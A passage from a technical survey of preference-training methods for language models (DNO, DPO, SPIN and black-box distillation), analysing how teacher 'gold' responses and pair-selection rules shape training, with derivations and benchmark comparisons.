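### Why pair counts matter with hard labels

Practical DNO replaces the graded target $z$ with 1 for every selected pair. Suppose one answer has a win rate of 0.8 against the learner and another has 0.6. With $\eta = 0.1$, the exact loss is smallest when the learner's odds of giving the first answer over the second have risen by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. Extra copies of the pair would not change that optimum. With a target of 1, the loss keeps falling as those odds rise, so how far an answer's probability moves depends on how many pairs contain it and how long training lasts.

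*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the effect on the final policy. The optimum of the DPO loss multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on how often each answer is chosen relative to how often it is rejected. When the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

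This formula contains no reward. If the teacher writes every chosen answer and the learner writes every rejected one, an answer gains probability because the teacher writes it more often than the learner does. The annotator's judgments affect training only if they change which answers enter each group.

Pair counts can also matter because a model has limited flexibility. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and a policy too simple to represent the ideal solution. Depending on the relative numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO could move the policy in the right direction, the wrong direction, or not at all, even though the data covered every answer. A large language model is far more flexible, but it still shares its parameters across all prompts and answers, so adding up to five comparisons with a gold response could change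 the outcome even if the annotator made no mistakes.

### The gold response as an opponent

Developers cannot observe exact win rates, so Rosset and colleagues describe estimating them from comparisons among the candidates. Each of the $K$ learner answers is compared with the other $K-1$ learner answers and the gold response, and its estimated reward is the share of these $K$ comparisons it wins. The gold response is compared only with the $K$ learner answers.

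This makes the estimate for the gold response a direct sample of $r_t$, its win rate against the learner. For a learner answer, the estimate measures something slightly different, because one of its $K$ opponents is the teacher. Let $w$ be its win rate against the other learner answers, and let $g$ be 1 if it beats the gold response and 0 if it loses. Including the gold response changes the estimate from $w$ to

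$$w + \frac{g - w}{K},$$

a shift of at most $1/K$. With five samples, an answer that beats the other four but loses to the teacher falls from 1 to 0.8. If the gold response beats all five, every learner estimate shrinks by a fifth, and so do the differences between them. The comparison with the teacher then stands out more, and the comparisons among the learner's answers stand out less.

Neither DNO implementation computes these win shares. Both use rubric scores, so a gold response can affect the learner's scores only by changing the standards the annotator applies to the six answers it reads together. Conversely, the learner's answers may affect the gold responses' scores. In the Llama run by Tsai and colleagues, the average gold score fell from 4.86 in the first round to 4.26 in the third as the learner improved, although the teacher had written all the gold responses in advance. Rosset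 and colleagues saw a smaller decline, from 4.99 to 4.59. However, each round used different prompts, so harder prompts could also explain the decline.

### Wins minus losses

The DPO gradient shows how the selected pairs combine. For one pair, let $\Delta = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, where $h$ is the log-ratio between the model in training and its reference. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model is frozen, so

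$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes the gradient in this form, where the pair's weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the first update of a round, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta = 0$ and every pair has weight $\beta/2$.

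Adding up the pairs for one prompt gives the combined direction in which training first moves the model:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_y \big[\text{wins}(y) - \text{losses}(y)\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The number in brackets is the answer's net push. The table applies this formula to the six scored answers from the earlier example. The counts do not come from either DNO paper.

| Which pairs enter training | $s_1$ (3) | $s_2$ (4) | $s_3$ (5) | $s_4$ (2) | $s_5$ (6) | Gold (5) |
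|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair rule of Tsai and colleagues | −3 | −1 | +2 | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Gold response always wins | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +5 |
| Only pairs in which the gold response wins by 2 points | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| No gold response | −2 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +3 | none |

When the teacher's answer is always marked as preferred, training pushes down the learner's best answer as strongly as its worst. Those pairs contain no information about which of the learner's habits are worth keeping. Training only on pairs where the teacher's answer is actually better avoids pushing down the learner's good answers, but never directly reinforces them.

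Under the full rule, adding the gold response makes a modest difference. It gives one more loss each to $s_1$ and $s_4$, which the teacher clearly beat, and one more win to $s_5$, which beat the teacher. The pushes on $s_2$ and $s_3$ stay the same. Each pair contributes one win and one loss, so the pushes on a prompt always add up to zero. The gold response gets +1, so the learner's own answers total −1.

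The gold response matters much more on prompts that the learner answers badly. Suppose all five learner answers score 4 or less and the gold response scores 6. Without the gold response, no answer qualifies as a positive, and the prompt contributes nothing. With it, the gold response gets a net push of +5 and each learner answer gets −1, the same as if the teacher's answer were always preferred. A DNO round with a weak learner can therefore resemble imitation of the teacher, even though DNO's rule allows either the teacher's or the learner's answer to be preferred.

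Kim and colleagues prove a more general result that agrees with these signs. In their analysis, a gradient step raises an answer's probability if its observed win rate exceeds the win rate implied by the current model. At the start of a round, the implied win rate is one half against every opponent, so an answer's probability rises if it wins more often than it loses. The probability of an answer that appears in no pair does not change. The theorem assumes that changing one answer does not affect the others, which is not true of real language models.

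The counts also describe only the first update. Once the model assigns a 90 percent preference to the right side of a pair, that pair's weight is a fifth of its initial value, and most of the remaining training signal comes from pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Even at the first update, responses with equal counts can change the model by different amounts. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The push on the correct token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so it is about ten times as large for a token with probability 0.01 as for one with probability 0.9. A gold response with many low-probability tokens can therefore change the model more than its single net win suggests.

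### Matching the teacher or satisfying the annotator

The pair rule also determines where repeated rounds can lead. If the teacher always wins, as in SPIN, learning stops once the learner's answers match the teacher's, even if the annotator could easily identify better ones. Each kind of answer is then chosen as often as it is rejected, so the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ in the earlier formula equals 1 everywhere, and the optimal policy is the one the learner already has.

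A single round trained to its optimum would overshoot that end point, exaggerating the teacher's differences from the learner instead of copying the teacher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio of the teacher's probability to the learner's to the tenth power. If the teacher writes an answer twice as often as the learner, that answer's probability would be multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. One pass over the data normally stops well short of this optimum.

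When the annotator decides every comparison, training can continue after the learner matches the teacher. Even if all six candidates came from one distribution, some would score higher than others, and training would still favour them. The gold response is compared with the learner's answers and only sometimes serves as an example to imitate. Once the learner's answers score higher, the gold response becomes a rejected answer, and training pushes the learner away from the teacher's text. The learner can surpass the teacher because the annotator only has to recognize good writing to choose the best of several answers.

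An ideal DNO round is mathematically guaranteed to produce a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with the previous learner, but Tsai and colleagues point out that this does not mean it beats a fixed teacher. If preferences are cyclic, a learner can improve on its previous version every round and still lose to an outside opponent. Success also depends on the annotator's preferences. If the annotator favours long answers, the learner can beat the teacher by writing longer ones.

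### When training makes the wrong text more likely

The DPO loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable. A gold response seems especially prone to this because the learner would rarely write it, and training can lower the loss just by making the learner's rejected answer less probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the shape of the logarithm gives the rejected answer a disproportionate influence on the loss. If both answers lose probability, other text must gain it, including text that no annotator has scored.

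In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability. They consider it benign if the text that gains probability is about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if that text is much worse. In one of their smallest tests, they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the tokens that gained most included "Yes".

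Their explanation concerns the similarity of the two answers, and does not require the chosen one to be improbable. At each position, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected answers. Their similarity measure, the CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

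The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two sums point in similar directions. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Training on high-scoring groups sharply lowered the chosen answers' probabilities, while training on low-scoring groups raised them. The edit distance between two answers, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

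This can make a learner's own samples riskier than outside text. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably, with both answers in each pair sampled from the model itself. For more than 70 percent of prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Training on human-labeled answers from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. Razin and colleagues call these "gold" responses too, but they did not come from one strong teacher. Pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer also tend to have lower CHES scores whatever their source, so the difference may not come from who wrote the answers.

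In DNO, a gold response probably differs more from a learner's answer than two learner samples differ from each other, which should reduce displacement. But pairs with a longer rejected answer tend to have higher CHES scores, and the learners' answers soon became longer than the teacher's. In Tsai and colleagues' third Mistral round, gold responses averaged about 1,450 characters and the learner's answers about 2,950. When the gold response is preferred in such a pair, the length difference makes displacement more likely. No one has measured which effect is stronger.

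Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a different mechanism, the squeezing effect, which occurs when training lowers the probability of text that is already improbable. A made-up example with four possible next tokens illustrates it. The last two columns give the probabilities after a single step that pushes down either the rare token D or the common token A, with the same step size and starting values in both cases.

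| Token | Before (%) | After a push against D (%) | After a push against A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 89.0 | 74.3 |
| B | 15 | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| C | 4 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Pushing down a likely token spreads its probability over the alternatives. Pushing down an unlikely one frees almost no probability, but it raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities. The most probable token therefore gains the most, and less probable tokens can lose probability even though the data didn't reject them. In a full model, shared parameters can spread this effect to the chosen answer, so long off-policy DPO training can make even the desired text less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the effect to the updates against rejected answers.

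The squeezing effect therefore makes a gold response most dangerous when it is the rejected answer, because the teacher's text may be very improbable under the learner. When the gold response is preferred, the rejected answer is a recent sample from the learner, which is usually probable enough to push down safely. Gold responses are rejected more often as the learner improves. In the third training round of Rosset and colleagues, the gold response was the rejected answer in about 32,400 of 50,400 new pairs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers the same explanation for the advantage of on-policy DPO: the model is more likely to have high confidence in the rejected answers. It also finds that supervised training on both answers before DPO weakens the squeezing effect, because it makes the rejected answer less improbable.

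*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* suggests that an improbable chosen answer may still cause problems of its own, but the evidence for this is less direct. Some of the paper's measurements are encouraging. Across several families of student models, the answers a teacher gave the highest probability were also among the most probable under the untrained students. A teacher's answer can be far from the learner's usual writing on some prompts and fairly close to it on others.

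Kim and colleagues found that one update on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also made an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely. This kind of generalization could let a gold response help a learner that never reproduces it. When they made one update on a large set of pairs, many chosen answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to overlap in meaning between different answers.

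Neither DNO study reports how the probabilities of the teacher's (gold) responses changed during training. Developers could record these separately for pairs where the teacher's response is preferred and pairs where it is rejected. If the teacher's responses become less likely even when they are preferred, the learner is probably lowering the loss mainly by making its own answers less likely. Developers would then need to check which text is becoming more likely instead.

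## Which comparisons to train on

A developer who has stored a gold response for each prompt can choose training pairs in at least four ways. The simplest is to leave out the gold response and train only on pairs of the learner's own answers. Another is to count the gold response as the winner over every learner answer, which makes the annotator unnecessary. This is the SPIN rule, named after the method of Chen and colleagues and applied here to a stronger model's answers instead of an SFT dataset. DNO-Restrictive keeps only pairs in which the annotator's scores confirm that the gold response beats a learner answer. The full DNO rule lets either the gold response or the learner answer win, and it also keeps pairs of learner answers.

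### Results in the two studies

Rosset and colleagues tested three of these rules, and Tsai and colleagues tested all four with Llama as the learner. Each cell below gives the LC win rate, then the raw win rate, in percent, after three rounds.

| Pairs used | Rosset and colleagues, against GPT-4 Turbo | Tsai and colleagues, against GPT-4o | Tsai and colleagues, against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
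| None (starting model) | 10.8 / 7.0 | 31.7 / 35.5 | 49.6 / 62.2 |
| No gold response | not tested | 37.0 / 40.9 | 55.4 / 66.2 |
| Gold response always wins (SPIN rule) | 16.2 / 16.1 | 35.2 / 42.0 | 50.3 / 66.8 |
| Only confirmed wins of the gold response (DNO-Restrictive) | 21.6 / 19.2 | 38.0 / 38.6 | 60.2 / 60.5 |
| Either side may win (full DNO) | 22.6 / 25.0 | 43.9 / 41.8 | 69.5 / 64.2 |

On the LC measure, the full rule comes first in every column, DNO-Restrictive second and the SPIN rule last. The raw win rates are less consistent. In the first study, the full rule beats DNO-Restrictive by 5.8 points on the raw measure but by only 1.0 point on LC. Its answers were about a quarter longer, which probably explains why length control removes most of the lead. In the second study's comparisons against GPT-4o, the lead is larger on LC (5.9 points) than on the raw measure (3.2 points). The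 SPIN rule has a slightly higher raw win rate than the full rule there.

Tsai and colleagues' main Llama run also used the full rule, so comparing it with the full run in the table gives a rough idea of how much these numbers can vary for other reasons. The main run's raw win rate against GPT-4o was 48.3 percent, 6.5 points above the table's full run, which is more than the whole spread among the four rules. On LC the two runs differ by only 1.4 points, while the other rules score 5.9 to 8.7 points below the full rule. The LC ranking is therefore better supported than the raw ranking, as long as the length adjustment works for the full run's very long answers.

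The MT-Bench scores don't support this ranking. Rosset and colleagues' three models averaged 7.55 under the SPIN rule, 7.46 under DNO-Restrictive and 7.48 under the full rule, all well above the starting model's 6.88. The benchmark has only 80 questions, probably too few to distinguish the three models.

### Leaving the gold response out

Only Tsai and colleagues removed the gold response. This lowered the LC win rate by 6.9 points against GPT-4o and by 14.1 points against GPT-4-0613, while the raw win rates changed by −0.9 and +1.9 points. Against GPT-4o, the run without gold responses still achieved a little under half of the full run's LC gain over the starting model, and most of its raw gain. The annotator and the learner's own samples can evidently produce much of the improvement without gold responses.

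Removing the gold response also removes every pair that includes it, about 35,000 of the 68,500 pairs selected in the full run. But a shortage of pairs is unlikely to explain the lower LC score, because the run with one learner sample per prompt reached 44.9 percent with only 6,733 pairs. Every pair in that run compared the learner with the teacher, since a single sample cannot form an S≻S pair.

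Putting these runs side by side suggests which comparisons matter most:

| Pair types in training | LC win rate against GPT-4o (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| S≻S only | 37.0 | 40.9 |
| T≻S only | 38.0 | 38.6 |
| T≻S and S≻T (one sample per prompt) | 44.9 | 39.7 |
| T≻S, S≻T and S≻S | 43.9 | 41.8 |

The two high LC scores come from the runs in which the learner's samples could be ranked either above or below the teacher's answers. Adding S≻S pairs gave no visible further improvement. This interpretation is based on single runs that also differ in the number of samples and updates, and the raw win rates don't follow the same pattern. A run with five samples and no S≻S pairs would test it directly, and would take no more compute than the runs already done.

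### How the pairs change from round to round

The full rule produces very different training data in the third round than in the first. The table shows the number of new pairs of each type, rounded to the nearest hundred. The S≻S counts for Llama are derived from the published shares.

| Learner and round | T≻S | S≻T | S≻S | Pairs with a learner positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, round 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 | 50 |
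| Orca-2.5, round 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 | 80 |
| Orca-2.5, round 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 | 86 |
| Llama, round 1 | 25,100 | 2,400 | 21,500 | 49 |
| Llama, round 2 | 12,900 | 11,300 | 14,100 | 66 |
| Llama, round 3 | 6,100 | 7,600 | 7,700 | 72 |
| Mistral, round 1 | 42,600 | 2,300 | 19,100 | 33 |
| Mistral, round 2 | 20,500 | 5,500 | 24,900 | 60 |
| Mistral, round 3 | 6,300 | 2,600 | 18,400 | 77 |

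In every run, the gold response wins most comparisons at first but supplies fewer positives as training continues. By the third round, Orca-2.5 won more than four times as many comparisons with the teacher as it lost, while Llama's wins and losses were close in number.

The last column can make a learner look closer to the teacher than it is. Mistral's share of learner positives rose to 77 percent, higher than Llama's, but most of those positives had beaten other Mistral answers. In direct comparisons, the gold response still won more than twice as often as it lost. Developers who want to know whether a learner has caught up should look at T≻S and S≻T separately.

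Even those two counts overstate the learner's performance, because each gold response is compared with five learner answers and the learner needs a smaller margin to win. Average scores avoid both problems. Llama's average rose from 3.28 in the first round to about 4.5 in the third, when the gold responses averaged 4.26. Mistral's rose from 3.48 to 4.13, still below the teacher's 4.66. A lead on the annotator's rubric doesn't necessarily carry over to a benchmark. After one more round of training, the final Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, lost 416 and tied one.

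### Why a fixed winner becomes a worse label

The SPIN rule does not account for this change. With 20,000 prompts and five learner answers each, it creates about 100,000 pairs per round and marks the gold response as preferred in all of them. Rosset and colleagues recorded how many of the five learner answers beat the gold response on an average prompt, so we can estimate how often the annotator would disagree with these labels.

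In the first round the figure was 0.49 answers, so the SPIN rule would contradict the annotator on about 10 percent of pairs. By the third round it had risen to 1.31 (26 percent of pairs) in the DNO-Restrictive run and 1.90 (38 percent) in the full run. A learner trained under the SPIN rule might improve more slowly and produce fewer such errors, but as the learner improved, the rule would still mark more of its good answers as bad.

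Unlike a random labelling error, which might affect any pair, this one always affects an answer that deserved reinforcement. Calling it an error assumes that the annotator is right. If the annotator prefers a learner's answer only because it is longer, the SPIN rule may happen to give the better label.

DNO-Restrictive avoids the false labels by discarding the pairs that would receive them. In its third round, only 9,900 of roughly 99,000 possible teacher comparisons qualified as confirmed teacher wins, while the learner did better in about 26,000. The rest were mostly ties and narrow wins. The supply of new training pairs therefore shrinks as the learner improves, from 42,400 in the first round to 17,500 in the second and 9,900 in the third.

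The loss of data had little effect on performance. At the start of the third round, answers from the DNO-Restrictive learner scored 5.21 on average, compared with 5.25 in the full run, and the final LC win rates differed by only a point. In that study, most of the improvement over the SPIN rule came from removing doubtful teacher wins. In the study by Tsai and colleagues, removing them gained 2.8 LC points against GPT-4o, and allowing learner wins and S≻S pairs gained another 5.9. Both studies support letting the annotator overrule the teacher, but their results differ on how much performance a developer loses by ignoring the learner's wins.

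### Falling scores in mathematics

Chat benchmarks can miss losses on other tasks. Rosset and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems. Accuracy fell from 0.635 before training to 0.572 after one round of full DNO and 0.542 after three. Under the SPIN rule it fell to 0.448. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so sampling error is about 0.014, too small to explain the drop under either method.

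This does not show in the average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, which rose from 0.652 to 0.675 under DNO and to 0.660 under the SPIN rule. The average rose largely because both models did much better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Rosset and colleagues had expected no decline on any of these tasks, since their training aimed at following instructions.

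False labels may have contributed to the larger drop under the SPIN rule. The rule always prefers the teacher's solution, even when the learner's is correct, so training would make correct reasoning less likely. But the rule alone doesn't determine the result, since Chen and colleagues used the same kind of rule with a different learner and dataset and reported a gain of more than 10 percent on GSM8K. Orca-2.5 may have had more reasoning ability to lose, because it came from a line of models trained specifically to reason.

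Tsai and colleagues did not run a mathematics benchmark, and they list a check for lost capabilities among the most important missing tests. Anyone who trains on general chat prompts with a gold response should run this check after each round, because in the DNO run two-thirds of the capability loss had appeared after the first round.

### Could plain imitation explain the gain?

A developer could fine-tune directly on the teacher's existing gold responses and skip the learner's samples, the scoring and the pair rules. If that worked as well as the full procedure, the extra steps would not be worth their cost.

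Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained several pretrained models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, with the common recipe of SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 followed by DPO on pairs that GPT-4 or Claude had ranked. The DPO stage raised win rates by more than 10 points for most models. But SFT alone, on answers written by the stronger model, matched or beat the two stages together for every model they tried. When the same strong model both wrote the answers and ranked the pairs, DPO added little or nothing to SFT. They concluded that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a stronger model for the feedback than for the SFT answers.

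Their second result matters most here, because the main DNO experiments also used one model to write the gold responses and rank the candidates. The experiment also resembles DNO in comparing teacher answers with learner answers. Sharma and colleagues built every pair this way because it produced better models than pairing two learner answers. This independently supports including a gold response, even though they are otherwise sceptical of preference training. Two important differences from DNO are that they trained for a single round and that their learners had received only a short stage of SFT, on 10 percent of the prompts.

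Sharma and colleagues simulate a model that chooses among 100 possible answers. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the learner's on the 40th. The learner does better by imitating 500,000 samples from the teacher than by training on 500,000 ranked pairs of its own samples, because those pairs contain almost no excellent answers to reinforce. They add that preference training could overtake imitation if the learner's samples included answers better than the teacher's.

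DNO addresses the shortage of good answers by adding the teacher's answer to the pool. In later rounds, the learner also seems to produce the better answers it needs to overtake the teacher. By the third round of the full run, the best of Orca-2.5's five answers beat the teacher's on 43.6 percent of prompts, up from 15.9 percent at the start. Training on S≻T pairs, where the student's answer is preferred to the teacher's, makes use of these answers, which imitating the teacher cannot do.

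Rosset and colleagues also tested fairly directly how much of DNO's gain comes from imitating GPT-4 Turbo. They fine-tuned Orca-2.5 on GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the UltraFeedback prompts for four passes. The raw win rate rose from 7.0 to 8.0 percent and the LC win rate from 10.8 to 11.6 percent, while DNO reached 25.0 and 22.6 percent. On these numbers, imitation explains less than a tenth of the gain.

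However, the control may have been weak. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used for most DNO runs, and two more passes over Orca-2.5's original instruction data raised the LC win rate further, to 15.9 percent. A better-tuned SFT run might have narrowed the gap, but closing it would have required a gain of far more than one point.

Tsai and colleagues did not run this control, so the objection remains open for Llama and Mistral. Their SFT baseline used the highest-rated answers in UltraFeedback, many of which came from models weaker than the Llama learner, rather than the answers they had collected from GPT-4o. Its LC win rate of 33.7 percent therefore does not measure the effect of imitating the gold responses.

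A larger study suggests that the answer depends on the learner. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open-weight chat models on about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. They compared this with a method that also trains on the learner's own samples. GPT-4o graded each model's answers against GPT-4o's own, with 50 meaning equal quality.

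| Learner and test prompts | Before training | SFT on the teacher's answers | Method with learner samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompts like those in training | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna questions | 47.9 | 48.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompts like those in training | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly questions | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 |

Imitation accounted for about four-fifths of Llama's gain on familiar prompts but only a quarter of Qwen's. Its share was smaller on less familiar prompts, and it lowered Qwen's score on the Dolly set. Ye and colleagues also found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by SFT shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the model trained on its own samples, yet received lower grades. This suggests that copying the teacher's wording is easier than copying what makes its answers good.

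SFT on the stored gold responses is a sensible control to run. It needs no new API calls and takes a few hours of training, and without it a developer cannot tell whether the preference stage was worth running.

### How close the SPIN rule is to imitation

The SPIN rule uses the DPO loss, but a round under this rule starts out as imitation. At the first update every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$, and the rejected answers are samples from the current learner. Averaged over such samples, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

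$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

Training still pushes down the probability of each rejected answer, but these pushes cancel across many unselected samples. This leaves only the push toward the teacher's answers, which equals the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* similarly has a theorem showing that DPO with fixed chosen answers and on-policy rejected answers approximates SFT on the chosen ones.

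The cancellation weakens during the round because the learner moves away from the version that wrote the rejected answers and the pairs no longer have equal weights. Sampling at a low temperature also makes the cancellation inexact from the start. These departures from exact cancellation seem to matter, since Rosset and colleagues' SPIN model reached a raw win rate of 16.1 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for their SFT model.

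This cancellation does not occur when an annotator selects the pairs, even at the first update, because most of the rejected answers are worse than the learner's average.

### When the teacher's text is the only signal

The SPIN rule makes more sense when a developer has no annotator. Companies often sell access to a model's text but not to its token probabilities. Training a smaller model on that text is called black-box distillation, and since late 2025 several groups have tried to improve on plain SFT by also using the learner's own answers. Their stated goal is for the learner to resemble the teacher, so they can mark the teacher's text as preferred without claiming that it is better.

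*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule in its simplest form. It samples one answer to each prompt from the learner before any training and stores it. The learner is then trained briefly with SFT on GPT-5-Chat's answers, followed by DPO in which the teacher's answer is always chosen and the stored answer always rejected. On prompts like those in training, four learners with 3 to 8 billion parameters scored 1.5 to 2.3 points higher than with SFT alone on the same scale, where 50 means parity. Llama 3.1 8B reached 51.8, about the same as the teacher's 51.7. The SFT scores came from the study by Ye and colleagues, so small differences in setup may have contributed to the gains.

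Using another small model's answers as the rejected ones, instead of the learner's own, lowered the score by about 1 point. Using deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o mini lowered it by 1.5 to 2.2 points. The DNO results agree on one point, that the learner gains most from comparisons that expose its own habits.

A further experiment seems to contradict the usual case for fresh samples. When Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the stored answers with new ones from the partly trained learner, scores fell:

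| Learner | SFT alone | Stored answers | Resampled at step 100 | Resampled at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.6 | 49.1 | 48.1 | 47.4 |

They explain that the newer answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so comparing the two is less useful. The cancellation described above is another possible explanation. Fresh, unselected samples leave a training signal close to that of SFT, and the scores after the later resampling are within 0.3 points of SFT alone. The stored answers come from before the SFT stage, so lowering their probability still moves the learner away from its earlier behavior. On either account, fresh samples are most useful when an annotator separates the good ones from the bad. SPIN's original results are an exception, because its learner kept improving over several rounds of new samples without an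 annotator.

The method also assumes that the teacher's answer is nearly always better than the learner's. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore restrict it to small learners, and warn that a model with 72 billion parameters or more may produce answers as good as the teacher's. The assumption is uncertain even for small learners. On the Vicuna questions, untrained Qwen2.5 7B scored 49.1 and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9, which suggests that many individual answers were about equally good.

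### Using the rule to train a scorer

Ye and colleagues' own method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), applies the rule less directly. They train a second model, the discriminator, to score the teacher's answer higher than the learner's. The discriminator then scores a group of new answers from the learner, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Training alternates between the two models, so the discriminator keeps adapting to the learner.

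This removes one fault of the SPIN rule. The discriminator is trained to prefer the teacher's answer every time, but the learner is updated by comparing its own answers with each other, so its best answer can still gain probability. Ye and colleagues also asked people to compare GAD's answers with those of the original models and the SFT models. In almost every matchup, people preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the other model's less than 30 percent of the time. These human judgments are useful because the field relies heavily on model judges.

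The scores still measure resemblance to the teacher. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the ideal discriminator's score is

$$r^\star(x,y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\tau$ is the distribution of the teacher's answers, $q$ is the distribution of the learner answers that the discriminator trained against, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer B 20 percent, while the learner does the reverse. A then scores $\log 16$, or about 2.8, higher than B. It would do so even if B were correct and A were wrong.

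The formula also makes the reward change whenever the learner does. Ma and colleagues reduce this instability by drawing half of the discriminator's comparisons from earlier versions of the learner, much as look-back does for DNO. With the same amount of discriminator training, this scored 1 to 2 points higher than using only the latest answers.

Training a model to resemble its teacher has limits in mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a version of GPT-5.2 as the teacher and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. All methods in the table used the same problems and reinforcement-learning settings and made one pass over the data.

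| Source of the reward | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.2 |
| GAD discriminator | 27.5 |
| Teacher as a judge | 62.5 |
| Teacher checks answers against a list of criteria | 65.0 |

Asking the teacher for judgments produced more than ten times the gain of training the learner to resemble the same teacher's text. GAD may need a longer run than this one, since Ye and colleagues trained for three passes, but the shorter run is unlikely to explain the whole 35-point difference. In a separate test with an open-weight teacher, SFT on the teacher's solutions raised accuracy by only 2.5 points.

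Hong and colleagues then measured the probability that different rewards score a correct solution above an incorrect one, which is 0.50 by chance. It was 0.90 for scores based on the list of criteria, but only 0.35 for the probability that the teacher model assigned to a solution. On these problems, the teacher tended to assign higher probabilities to incorrect solutions.

The SPIN rule is therefore reasonable when a developer has only the teacher's text, the learner is clearly weaker, and style and general helpfulness matter more than a checkable answer. In DNO's setting, the developer already pays an annotator to score all six answers, so ignoring the scores saves nothing unless the developer stops collecting them. When the scores are available, the full rule is the best-supported choice. DNO-Restrictive is a reasonable alternative for the first round, when the teacher wins most comparisons.

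## How much outside text to use, and when

Most studies of mixed training data use outside answers from many models and only one round of training, so they are only indirect evidence about a recipe with one teacher and several rounds. They also count outside text in different ways. For example, one-sixth of DNO's candidate answers are outside text, but the rule for choosing pairs changes that share in training. A more useful figure for comparing studies is the share of answers in the training pairs that come from outside, counting an answer once for each pair it appears in.

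### An equal mix in a single round

Li and Khashabi kept the number of training pairs fixed and changed only where the answers came from. Their learners were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama 3.1 model with SFT but no preference training. The outside answers came from the public datasets UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass over the data.

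| Learner and dataset | Before training | Outside answers only | Learner's answers only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, UltraFeedback | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 |
| Tulu, HelpSteer2 | 8.52 | 14.74 | 15.26 | 21.11 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 24.36 | 24.81 | 25.09 | 29.12 |

The mix does best in every row, and the two pure sources never differ by more than a point. Li and Khashabi also tried other proportions on UltraFeedback, and equal shares worked best for both learners.

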